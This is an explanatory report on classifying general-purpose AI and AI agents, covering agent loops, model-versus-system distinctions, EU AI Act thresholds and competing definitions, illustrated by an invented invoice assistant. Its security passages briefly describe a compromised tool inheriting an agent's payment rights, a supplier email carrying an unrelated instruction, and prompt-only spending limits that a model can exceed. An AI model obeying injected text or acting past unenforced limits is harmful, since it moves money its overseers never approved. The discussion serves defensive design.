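# Telling general-purpose AI from autonomous agents, and sorting agents by function

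## What has to be classified, and why it matters

General-purpose AI can do many different kinds of task, such as summarising a contract, writing computer code or translating a letter. An AI agent pursues a goal by repeatedly taking in information, choosing actions and carrying them out. It counts as autonomous if it takes at least some consequential actions without a person approving each one. Many current products are both general-purpose AI and autonomous agents, which is probably why people so often swap the names. The looser label "agentic AI" adds to the confusion because it can mean one agent, several agents or just agent-like behaviour.

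The difference matters because some laws specifically address general-purpose AI and some security guidance specifically addresses agents. Anyone who wants to follow either must first work out what kind of system they have. For an agent, they also need to know its function, because an agent that edits software and one that answers customers may run on the same technology but go wrong in quite different ways.

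### How a language model becomes an agent

Most agents covered by current guidance are built on a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in response to other text, called the prompt. Weber (2026) writes in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* that "an LLM cannot act; it can only produce text." If someone types "email the supplier", the LLM produces the wording of an email, but a person has to copy it out and send it.

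Software around the model carries out actions for it. Engineers call this software the harness, or sometimes scaffolding, though *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the two words for separate parts. The harness lists in the prompt the tools that the model may call. A tool is a function that fetches information or changes something, such as a search, a file edit, or a payment. To use one, the model emits a short structured request with the tool's name and inputs, and the harness runs the function. *How tool use works*, documentation from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The harness also holds the passwords and service connections, as Weber points out.

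Repetition turns this into an agent. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness builds a prompt from the user's request and its own standing instructions and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call. If it returns a tool call, the harness executes it, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again. The cycle stops when the model returns a message with no tool call. Because Codex resends the full history every time, the prompt keeps growing, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls on one request and fill the model's context window.

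Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* follows one small job. A programmer types an instruction to fix the failing tests in a file named auth.ts. (Tests are short programs that check whether other code behaves as it should.) In the first round, the model calls a command-line tool to run the tests, and the harness runs them and returns the output, which shows three failures. In the second round, the model calls for the contents of auth.ts and its test file, and the harness supplies both. In the third round, the model calls an editing tool to change auth.ts, then the command line again to re-run the tests, and all three pass. The fourth reply reports the fix in plain text and contains no tool call, so the loop ends.

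The programmer wrote one sentence, which did not mention the second file. Each step depended on the result of the previous one, whereas a fixed script would have run the same commands regardless of the test results. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses this dependence on earlier results to distinguish agents from single model calls and from automation that does not adjust as it runs, although definitions differ on how much more an agent needs.

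Guo and colleagues write that "a proposal is not an executed action," a distinction that directly affects the choice of controls. The harness can block the model's call before it changes a file. In Anthropic's harness, the model receives a rejection message when a call is blocked, and it then usually tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. An operator can also cap the number of rounds. In the example, a cap of two would have ended the job before the model edited auth.ts.

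### Model, system and deployment

If the harness does the acting, then knowing which model a product uses is not enough to classify the product. The terms needed to explain this are poorly defined. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) collected 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model" from academic papers and official documents, with some double counting. Definitions of a model often describe it only as part of a system, which is circular if the question is where one ends and the other begins. For today's neural networks, Sun and colleagues propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes much the same distinction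 and counts content filters among the components of a system.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and connections to other applications. Deployment means making a system available for its intended use, either inside the company that built it or to customers. One company may deploy a customer-service chatbot that runs on another company's system, so the company that decides what the model can access may not be the one that knows most about it.

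The same model can therefore sit inside a chatbot and inside an agent. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all of them run on GPT, Claude or Gemini, the model families behind the best-known chatbots. Sorting products by their underlying model would put a chatbot and an agent that books travel in the same category.

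Even the system may be too coarse a unit to classify. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents has a setting for how much approval the agent needs. In one mode the agent explores and plans without editing the user's source files, and in another it edits files with no approval at all. The model and software are the same in both, so a single line of configuration determines whether a person sees a change before it is made. In Codex, the difference can come from the tools a user adds. Its sandbox, which limits the files and networks a command can access, covers only the command-line tool that comes with Codex. Tools that a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits. Two people with identical copies of Codex may therefore be running systems with quite different access, and a review of the product as shipped would miss the difference.

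Some experimental evidence supports looking at the whole system rather than the model alone. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites tests by Yin and colleagues on 750 embodied tasks, meaning tasks for a robot or a simulated body, in which the agent's architecture affected safety more than the choice of model did. These tasks differ from office work, so the result is at best suggestive for an agent that handles email. Still, it is safer to assume that a model's good test results as a chatbot do not carry over to the same model with tools. Classification should therefore apply to the deployed system, with the tools and permissions it actually has.

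### Generality and agency are separate questions

A system may be able to do many kinds of task or only a few, and in either case it may or may not pursue goals by acting. Here is an example of each of the four combinations.

| | Not an agent | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | A spam filter, which labels one message at a time | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go move by move |
| General | A plain chat model with no tools | An agent that operates a computer through its browser and files |

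The spam filter labels a message and does nothing more. AlphaGo responds to a changing board throughout a game to try to win, but it can only play Go. A thermostat might belong in the same cell as AlphaGo, since it measures the temperature, switches the heating and measures again, though many definitions of an agent would exclude anything so simple. The plain chat model can discuss nearly any subject, but it changes nothing outside the conversation unless a person acts on its answer.

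Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, make the separation explicit by rating systems on several scales from 0 to 5, with generality on one scale and autonomy on another. (The remaining two are efficacy, or how much a system can change its surroundings, and the complexity of the goals it can handle.) Their ratings for four systems include these:

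| System | Autonomy | Generality |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 2 |

The Waymo car is the most autonomous of the four systems but also one of the narrower ones, and the two language systems have the same generality score but differ in autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assigned these scores by judgement rather than measurement, and the systems are now old. Still, it would be hard to justify any ranking in which autonomy and generality rose together.

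Autonomy and generality both come in degrees, which the simple four-way table doesn't show. Chat-only ChatGPT, for example, is rated 2 for autonomy, well above zero. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's complaint about an earlier scheme that sorted systems into just "narrow" and "general". The table's four cells are best read as extremes, with most real products somewhere in between. Plain chat models in particular are becoming scarce, because the chat windows people now use come with tools that the model can often call unprompted.

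Some of the confusion comes from respectable sources that combine the two questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists agents as one type of general-purpose AI, next to image generators, which excludes agents that aren't general-purpose, such as AlphaGo. Staufer and colleagues include only systems with some generality in their index of agents. According to *The Start Button Problem* (2025), definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across the full range of cognitive tasks, often require both generality and autonomy. These approaches are reasonable for their purposes, but readers can infer little about how general a system is from its appearance on a list of agents unless they check what the list required.

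### An invoice assistant in three versions

The later steps use an invented example of a firm with an assistant that handles its suppliers' invoices. The assistant has three versions, all of which run on the same general-purpose language model.

Version 1 is a chat window. An employee pastes in the text of an invoice and asks when it is due or whether the tax is correct, and the model answers. The model has no tools, so the employee has to take any action that follows.

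Version 2 has tools and a loop. It reads a shared mailbox, looks up suppliers and drafts payments. In a typical run, it might open a new message, find an invoice, check the sender against the supplier's details and prepare a transfer for the amount due. If the details do not match, it may search again. A person must approve each payment before any money moves.

Version 3 does all this and is also connected to the firm's bank, where it can make payments of up to 500 euros without approval. A person still has to approve larger payments.

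By the loop described above, version 1 falls on the chat side and version 3 is plainly an autonomous agent. Version 2 is harder to classify because it chooses its own steps, but a person must approve the only action that costs money. Whether it counts as autonomous depends on how much its unsupervised reading and searching matter. Generality is also hard to classify, because the model could write a sonnet or debug a program, while the assistant built on it handles invoices. The model may therefore be general-purpose even if the product is not.

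### What depends on the answer

First, a system's classification affects which legal duties apply. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, gives different duties to an AI product's providers and deployers and treats models and systems separately, as Sun and colleagues explain. The invoice assistant could easily involve a company that trained the model, a vendor that built the harness and the firm that connected its own bank account.

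Courts and regulators have already had to decide whether a fault lies in a model or in the system built on it. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, were convicted of producing obscene material. The court held the system's developer responsible because the system's components had drawn the material out of the model. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train its underlying model, then let the service return after OpenAI added disclosures. These changed the service, but the model may have retained any personal data it had absorbed in training.

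Security controls change too, because, as Staufer and colleagues observe, a chatbot often does damage through a person who acts on its output, while an agent can do the damage directly. If version 1 misreads a bank account number, an employee has a chance to notice before paying, but version 3 may send the money before anyone sees the mistake.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six security agencies from five countries wrote in 2026, describes a scenario close to version 3. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only at the start. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses and gains all of the agent's permissions, including the ability to approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. To guard against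 this, the agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity and only the permissions its task needs, and checking those permissions at every request. Most of that advice doesn't apply to version 1, which has no tools or account access.

The agencies go further and advise organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this is an argument against building version 3 at all, because paying money out of a bank account is hard to describe as non-sensitive. A firm that classified version 3 as a chatbot because an earlier version was one would not see that the advice applied. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn of the opposite mistake, burdening low-impact systems with safeguards for no good reason. Requiring bank-grade controls for version 1 would be an example.

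The agencies want the people who design or operate a system to decide which actions need human approval, and they warn against leaving that decision to the agent. In version 3, somebody has to choose the 500-euro limit and answer for it. They also have to set the limit in the harness or at the bank, where it stops the payment whatever the model produces. If the limit exists only in the model's prompt, the model can still emit a call to pay 5,000 euros, and a harness with no limit of its own will carry it out.

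## Deciding whether an AI is general-purpose

The language model inside the invoice assistant looks general-purpose. Whether it counts as general-purpose depends on the test used, because people use "general AI" to mean AI as a whole, general-purpose AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI).

| What people mean | Test | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a whole | Does a machine produce predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people set? | A spam filter | A spreadsheet that adds up a column, on most readings |
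| General-purpose AI | Can it competently do a wide range of different tasks? | A chat model | A spam filter |
| AGI | Does it match people across the full range of cognitive tasks? | No agreed example | AlphaGo |

Someone who mistakes general-purpose AI for AGI may conclude that a rule about it applies to nothing now on sale, while someone who thinks the term covers all AI will waste time applying the rule to spam filters.

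### AI as a whole, and its new American name

The definition of AI in US federal law is typical of the broadest kind. It covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives that people define, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" (15 U.S.C. § 9401(3)). A system doesn't have to do this well or do more than one thing, so the spam filter and every version of the invoice assistant qualify.

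On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order uses the existing definition in section 9401(3), so the new term covers the same technologies. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording for now.

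The name is misleading because AI developers already use "superintelligence" for a much higher standard. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes one executive's fairly standard definition of it as an intelligence that "surpasses the best human minds across virtually every field". The order, however, applies the term even to a spam filter. The name followed a poll of Trump's social media followers, not a technical test. "Super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with 65% of the vote, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

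A day later, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence", regardless of the name the federal government prefers. The governor's announcement, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), is subtitled "Signs executive order declaring the obvious".

Federal agencies have mostly complied, but Giella found both terms side by side in December. The State Department's page on Pax Silica, an initiative to strengthen the AI supply chain, describes it as an effort on Super Intelligence, then uses "AI" four times. The Energy Department announced awards for Super Intelligence in science, but half of the 12 Office of Science projects it listed include the term "AI". Representative Ted Lieu of California expects Congress to use "SI" only for frontier language models that come close to real superintelligence. If that happens,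 "SI" will mean any AI in an agency's report but only the most advanced models in Congress.

A legal definition might settle whether an AI is general-purpose. The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to propose one, until around 28 November. No draft appears to have become public by 6 December, though he may have submitted one privately.

Until there is a new definition, "SI" in a federal document that relies on the order means AI in the old, broad sense. A supplier with no superintelligent systems may therefore still have "SI" to report in a federal questionnaire. Dickey (2026), in *AI by any other name?*, warns managers of AI compliance programmes that they will have to manage two vocabularies that may not match in every legal or practical context. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary US standards for AI, has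 already begun to update its communications, so anyone looking for its guidance may need to search for both terms.

### The European test for general-purpose AI

The European Union's AI Act has a narrower definition, which distinguishes general-purpose models from other AI. A model qualifies under Article 3(63) if it displays significant generality, is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be integrated into a variety of other systems. The definition applies however a company releases the model, but it excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

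None of these conditions has a numerical threshold. It is not obvious how many tasks make a wide range, or whether translating French and translating German are distinct tasks. The Act's preamble helps a little by suggesting that a model counts as general-purpose if it has at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and was trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data. In self-supervision, a model learns from raw material, for example by predicting the next word of a text, so people don't have to label the answers.

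The European Commission turned this into a more practical test in its July 2025 guidelines. As a guide, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication) and it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. The Commission counts operations because the total reflects both the size of the model and the amount of training data, while the number of parameters reflects only the size.

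Engineers often estimate the total for a language model as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training text. Llama 2 7B, which Meta released in 2023, has about 7 billion parameters and learned from about 2 trillion tokens. That gives

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²²

which is just under the threshold. Llama 3 8B, from the following year, is hardly any bigger, but Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. Its total is about 7.2 × 10²³, well over the threshold. Both models can hold a conversation, summarise a document and write simple code, so it would be odd to call only the newer one general.

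The Commission allows for this by treating the figure as indicative, since computing power is only a convenient stand-in for breadth. A model below the threshold can still be general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks, and a model above it can fall outside the definition if it does not. The Commission's example of a model in scope is one trained on a broad range of text from the internet and other sources, using 10²⁴ operations. A model trained only to transcribe speech is out of scope, even though it produces text and may have taken more than 10²³ operations to train. The Commission also excludes models that only play chess or video games and models that only simulate the weather.

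The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats models and systems as general-purpose if they can perform a wide variety of tasks, without setting a threshold. This is close to the first part of the European definition. It is probably enough for a scientific review, which doesn't have to decide which companies owe a legal duty, but a company that trained its model with just under 10²³ operations may want more certainty.

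Neither definition requires a system to act. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act has no separate category for agents. An agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model and usually has some form of interface, which makes it an AI system too, so the existing definitions cover it. Autonomy and tool use do not make a narrow model general, but the Commission may consider them when it decides whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, a finding that brings extra duties.

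### A general-purpose model in a single-purpose product

The invoice assistant's model almost certainly passes the European test, but this doesn't settle whether the assistant itself is general-purpose. Article 3(66) of the Act separately defines a general-purpose AI system as one that uses a general-purpose AI model and can itself serve a variety of purposes, either directly or as part of other systems.

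Version 1, the chat window, is probably general-purpose. The firm intended it for invoices, but an employee can also ask it to improve a personal letter. Versions 2 and 3 are less clear. If the firm lets them read only the invoice mailbox and gives them tools only for looking up suppliers and handling payments, there's a good case that they serve one purpose.

The earlier, interim edition of the international safety report (May 2024) would have led to a different answer. It counted a system as general-purpose if it ran on a general-purpose model or on a specialised model derived from one. All three versions meet that test, as does nearly every other product that contains a large language model.

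A firm would do better to record separately whether the model and the product are general-purpose. For version 3, the record would show a general-purpose model inside a product that the firm built for one purpose. The broader definition puts an invoice assistant in the same class as ChatGPT, so someone might reasonably prefer the narrower European one. However, the product's purpose can give a false sense of security, because the model still responds to whatever text reaches it. A supplier's email could contain a request that has nothing to do with invoices, and the model may be able to carry it out if the assistant's tools are flexible enough.

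### Grades of generality

A yes-or-no answer also groups very unequal systems together. Llama 2 7B and the best models of late 2026 might both count as general-purpose, though their capabilities differ enormously. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to a simple division into narrow and general for this reason, and argue that people need to know how general a system is before they can reasonably forecast its impact. Their scale of generality has five grades above zero.

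| Grade | What the system can do | Systems they put there |
|---|---|---|
| G.0 | No task in any domain | None |
| G.1 | One specific task, with no transfer even to closely related ones | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A set of closely related tasks with a common structure | Waymo self-driving car |
| G.3 | Tasks in several domains that call for different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
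| G.4 | Tasks in the majority of human cognitive domains | None |
| G.5 | The entire range of human cognitive tasks | None |

The grade can help a regulator decide how widely a rule should apply. A highly specialised agent may cause serious trouble in its own field, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think it unlikely to have systemic effects across many sectors. Rules for that field may therefore be enough, as road safety rules might be for a self-driving car. A general-purpose agent can carry a fault from one field to another, or behave unexpectedly when someone uses it in a context its developers never considered, and rules for a single sector would not cover many of these problems.

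The scale is vague in the middle. Grades G.1 and G.2 require mastery, but G.3 only requires a system to "operate successfully" across different domains. ChatGPT-3.5 made frequent mistakes in arithmetic and still received the same grade as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model. Two evaluators could also disagree about where one domain ends and the next begins. Today's leading models probably belong in G.4, but the scale includes no measurement that would prove it.

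### Measuring systems against people

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind had already separated breadth from quality in *Levels of AGI* (2023), classing systems as narrow or general and then grading their performance against that of skilled adults. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" system reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" system reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

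The grid places AlphaGo under Virtuoso Narrow AI and the chatbots of 2023 under Emerging AGI. These ratings are now historical, but the grid still improves on a single scale of generality because it separates systems that do many things badly from systems that do many things well. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection applies to the grid's generality axis, which offers only "narrow" and "general". A self-driving car, which has to handle many related tasks, would probably fall in the same column as a program that only plays Go.

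Calling a 2023 chatbot a kind of AGI may surprise readers who expect AGI to be at least as capable as a person. Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require just that. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure it, they took a theory that psychologists use to design human intelligence tests and drew ten broad abilities from it:

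- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system with all 100 has reached AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing but none for storing long-term memories, because it could not keep learning from its experience as a person does. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so these scores illustrate the method rather than AI's current progress toward AGI.

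The equal weights are a choice rather than an empirical finding. A system with full marks in nine abilities and zero in long-term storage would score 90%, yet each day it would remember nothing from the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about this and recommend looking at the separate scores. They also describe how developers can disguise a missing ability, for instance by including so much of a past conversation in a very long prompt that the model seems to remember it.

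For most classification work, AGI is the least useful of the three ideas. The invoice assistant's model can be general-purpose under European law whatever its score, and people can ask what the assistant can do with the firm's bank account without first deciding whether AGI exists.

### Whether general capability brings agency with it

Neither of these approaches to AGI requires a system to act on its own. Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate scale, and Hendrycks and colleagues measure a system's abilities regardless of how it uses them. If very general systems all turned out to be agents anyway, guidance for agents would cover them, and there would be less need for separate guidance on general-purpose AI.

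Definitions of AI agents don't settle how generality relates to agency. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel include generality among the four properties they use to describe agents, but acknowledge that not every definition mentions it. The five dimensions in *Defining AI Agents* don't include it. AlphaGo is a clear enough example of an agent without much generality, but it doesn't show whether a system can be general without being an agent.

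One theoretical model ties generality to agency. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a general agent, which would learn any computable pattern and make the best possible decisions in any computable environment. No real computer could run it. In AIXI, being general means choosing actions well in every environment. Because that definition includes agency, AIXI is a poor test of whether a system could be general in some other way.

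#### Drexler's AI services

Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI could come to perform every task without any single system becoming a general agent. In this model, which he called comprehensive AI services, companies would develop many systems that each do a bounded job, such as translating a document, designing a circuit or testing a program. Some of these services would develop new ones to handle new kinds of tasks, so the collection as a whole would be general.

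AI research also consists of tasks that companies can automate one by one, so AI could improve rapidly without a single agent that rewrites itself, contrary to what some people expect. Drexler accepted that some services might be agents but saw no need for a general agent at the centre.

If Drexler is right, guidance that covers only agents could leave a large gap. Suppose the firm replaces version 3 with separate services that read invoices, check suppliers and draft payments. A fixed script passes the work between them and sends any draft payment of up to 500 euros to the bank. No service pursues a goal over several steps, and the script never changes course, so under many definitions there is no agent. The firm still makes payments without anyone's approval, and a forged invoice could fool this system much as it could fool version 3.

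#### Bengio's Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a general system that would not be an agent. Their "Scientist AI" has two parts: a world model that generates theories to explain the available data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Its answers are probabilities that account for uncertainty about which theory is correct. If asked whether a drug will shrink a tumour, the system would estimate the probability, but its training would not reward it for getting someone to try the drug.

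Bengio and colleagues contrast this with training a system to imitate or please people, which they fear can produce hidden goals. They also propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and other software would block the action if that probability was too high.

Guidance that covers only agents would not apply to a Scientist AI that only answered questions. This would be a serious omission, because a system that explains biology well could explain something dangerous to a person who means to use it. The guardrail, however, is part of a deployed agent, so a review of that agent should include it. If the guardrail underestimated the risk of a payment in version 3, the money would go out just as it would if the agent itself had made a mistake.

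#### Gwern's case for agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen made the main argument on the other side, that developers will keep turning tools into agents because agents have advantages over tools. A tool AI works out an answer and leaves any action to a person. Holden Karnofsky had offered Google Maps as a model in 2012, because it plans a route but doesn't drive the car.

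Some of the advantages are economic. Having a person approve every step is slow and expensive, so companies that drop this requirement can often beat those that don't. In high-speed trading, for example, a program that only recommends a trade will be too late if a competitor's program has already placed it.

Gwern also argued that agents become more intelligent. A system can learn more from its data if it chooses which examples to study or which experiment to run next. It can solve harder problems if it decides where to look for information and how long to spend on each part. Gwern counts these choices as actions, and training a system to make them well is much like training it to act in the outside world. If so, a developer who refuses to build agents will have systems that fall behind even at answering questions.

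#### What the evidence supports

Much depends on whether such internal choices count as the kind of agency that matters for safety. A model that spends longer on a difficult step in a proof has made a choice, but it has not sent an email or moved any money. Drexler could accept nearly everything Gwern says about learning and still describe the result as a service with a bounded task. Bengio and colleagues would find that description harder to accept, because they worry about goals that develop during training, before anyone connects the system to a tool.

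The history of language models partly supports both sides. Developers first obtained broad ability by training models to predict text, without giving them any goal in the outside world. This counts against the strongest version of Gwern's argument, that a system has to be an agent to be general. But companies then gave these models tools and trained them with rewards for completing long tasks, much as Gwern predicted. Staufer and colleagues found that today's agents rely heavily on chatbot models, which also fits this prediction, though it shows only what companies found worth building, not that they had no alternative.

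A Scientist AI would face the same commercial pressure. Even if Bengio and colleagues build a model with no goals of its own, a programmer could turn it into an agent with a short loop that repeatedly prompts it for the action most likely to achieve a goal and then carries out that action. So a claim that a model is non-agentic should not exempt every product that contains it.

On Gwern's view, agent-only guidance would eventually cover most of the powerful general systems, because companies would turn them into agents, but it would cover each one late. In the invoice example, no guidance would apply to version 1 until somebody connected the mailbox, and that person might think they were adding a convenient feature rather than building an agent. By then the firm would have chosen its model and might rely on it. The firm could avoid this by assessing the general-purpose model before putting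 version 1 into use, and applying the guidance for agents as soon as anyone proposes giving it a tool.

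## Deciding whether a system is an agent

A firm that plans to apply the guidance for agents once its chatbot can use a tool has to know what counts as an agent. Researchers, companies and governments define the term very differently. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) describes two papers from the same AI conference that both use "agent" in their titles. One links several language models in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, and the other trains systems to play games such as hide and seek in a simulated world.

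Users get confused as well. Lassiter and Bent's *Defining AI Agents* cites research by Shome and colleagues in which people couldn't tell how far an agent might go on a single instruction. Some hesitated to type anything, which Shome and colleagues call "prompt gambling".

### From thermostats to language models

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* gives one of the broadest definitions of an agent. As Kasirzadeh and Gabriel quote it, an agent is anything that people can view as "perceiving its environment through sensors and acting upon that environment through effectors". A thermostat qualifies because it has a thermometer as a sensor and a switch as an effector. So does a spam filter, if reading a message counts as perceiving and labelling it counts as acting. Bent notes that the textbook also gives a fuller list of characteristics,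 which includes adapting to change and creating goals, and a thermostat would probably not meet it.

In 1996, Stan Franklin and Art Graesser defined an autonomous agent more narrowly, as a system that is part of an environment and acts on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", in a way that affects what it senses later. This probably excludes the spam filter, because labelling one message doesn't normally change the next. The thermostat does affect what it senses later, because it turns on the heating and then measures the warmer room, so whether it is an agent depends on whether a set temperature counts as an agenda.

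In 1995, Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings feared that "agent" might become a "noise term", and they offered two notions of agency. Under the weak notion, an agent works on its own, responds to its surroundings in good time, takes the initiative towards its goals and interacts with other agents. An ordinary thermostat doesn't qualify because it does not take the initiative or interact with other agents. The strong notion adds human-like properties such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. This would be awkward to use in a security review of an invoice assistant, because reviewers would have to decide whether the assistant has beliefs. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel explicitly leave human-like mental states out of their account.

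Scientists in different fields would still disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent. According to Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, control theorists require only a target and a feedback loop that corrects departures from it, which a thermostat has. Cognitive scientists expect memory and an explicit representation of goals. Hallgren proposes treating "agent" as a way of modelling a system, to use when it improves predictions.

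Checking whether a system's goals help predict its behavior works fairly well as a test of agency in software. Anyone can predict what a thermostat will do from its wiring and the room temperature, and describing its goals adds nothing. But knowing the goal of version 3 of the invoice assistant helps a great deal in predicting how it will handle an odd invoice, because nobody wrote out its steps in advance.

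Companies that sell agents define them with their own products in mind. *Defining AI Agents* quotes OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Taken literally, this could include a fixed script that finishes a job unaided, or a thermostat that heats a house for its owner. Anthropic's definition excludes both because it requires language models that "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". LangChain, which makes software for building agents, requires only that a language model decide an application's control flow, meaning which step runs next, so a program in which a model chooses between two branches might qualify.

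Weber's survey defines an AI agent even more broadly, as any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, with or without tools. By that definition, even version 1 of the invoice assistant contains an agent. The definition suits Weber's purpose of naming the building blocks of larger systems, but it would be a poor guide to which systems need security controls.

Lawmakers also have to choose a definition. US Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a 2026 bill, would cover consumer-facing agents. *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, in The Regulatory Review, describes these as programs that use an AI model to plan, act and use tools autonomously to complete a task, rather than just respond to a single prompt.

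The table lists the definitions from least to most demanding, but the order is only approximate because Weber's definition excludes the thermostat and includes a plain chat model.

| Definition | What an agent must do or have | Thermostat | Plain chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | Sense and act | Yes | Yes, if a reply is an action |
| Weber | Take a prompt and return a response | No | Yes |
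| Franklin and Graesser | Pursue an agenda over time and affect what it later senses | Yes, if a set temperature is an agenda | Unclear |
| OpenAI | Accomplish tasks independently for someone | Arguably | Arguably |
| Wooldridge and Jennings, weak notion | Work alone, respond, take the initiative and interact with other agents | No | No |
| Anthropic | Have a language model direct its steps and tools | No | No |
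| AI AGENT Act | Use an AI model to plan, act and use tools autonomously | No | No |
| Wooldridge and Jennings, strong notion | Also have knowledge, beliefs, intentions and obligations | No | Not on most views |

### What the definitions have in common

In February 2026, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, compared existing definitions in *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, matching the features they list to the parts of its own definition of an AI system. PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is* reports how often each feature appeared in the 18 sources the OECD reviewed.

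| Feature | How common it is |
|---|---|
| Objectives | 18 of 18 sources |
| Outputs, usually in the form of actions | 18 of 18 sources |
| Autonomy | In most definitions |
| Influence on the environment | Frequent |
| Adaptiveness | Frequent |
| Inference, or working out an output from an input | Frequent, but often only implied |
| Data and input | 4 of 18 sources |

The two unanimous features, having an objective and producing outputs, don't help much with classification, because even a spam filter has both. The whole list comes from a definition of AI systems in general, so most AI has most of these features to some degree. The counts show what people emphasise when they write about agents, but not how much autonomy or influence a system needs to count as one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also found autonomy in all seven of the definitions they compared, and they complain that there is no standard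 way to measure it.

The low count for data and input suggests that people assume an agent receives information. A security reviewer shouldn't overlook this input, because an attacker can often reach an agent through the material it reads. In version 3, that material comes from a mailbox that any stranger can write to.

*Mind the Gap* (Jego, 2026) compares eleven official and industry frameworks more critically. One complaint is that they confuse what a model can do with the architecture around it, which would make the three versions of the invoice assistant hard to tell apart. Jego also objects to treating autonomy as a single quantity. Version 2 can search freely but can't make a payment, and one overall score would hide that difference.

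*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) quotes the statement in Singapore's January 2026 framework for agentic AI that "there is no consensus on what defines an agent". The framework instead lists common features: agents usually plan and act with some independence, over several steps, to achieve a goal that a user has set.

### "AI agent", "autonomous agent" and "agentic AI"

Franklin and Graesser treated autonomy as part of being an agent, and Wooldridge's 1999 definition also requires "autonomous action". If every agent is autonomous, the adjective in "autonomous agent" is redundant. It is more useful for distinguishing version 3 from version 2. It's reasonable to call both AI agents, but only version 3, which can pay without approval, is autonomous.

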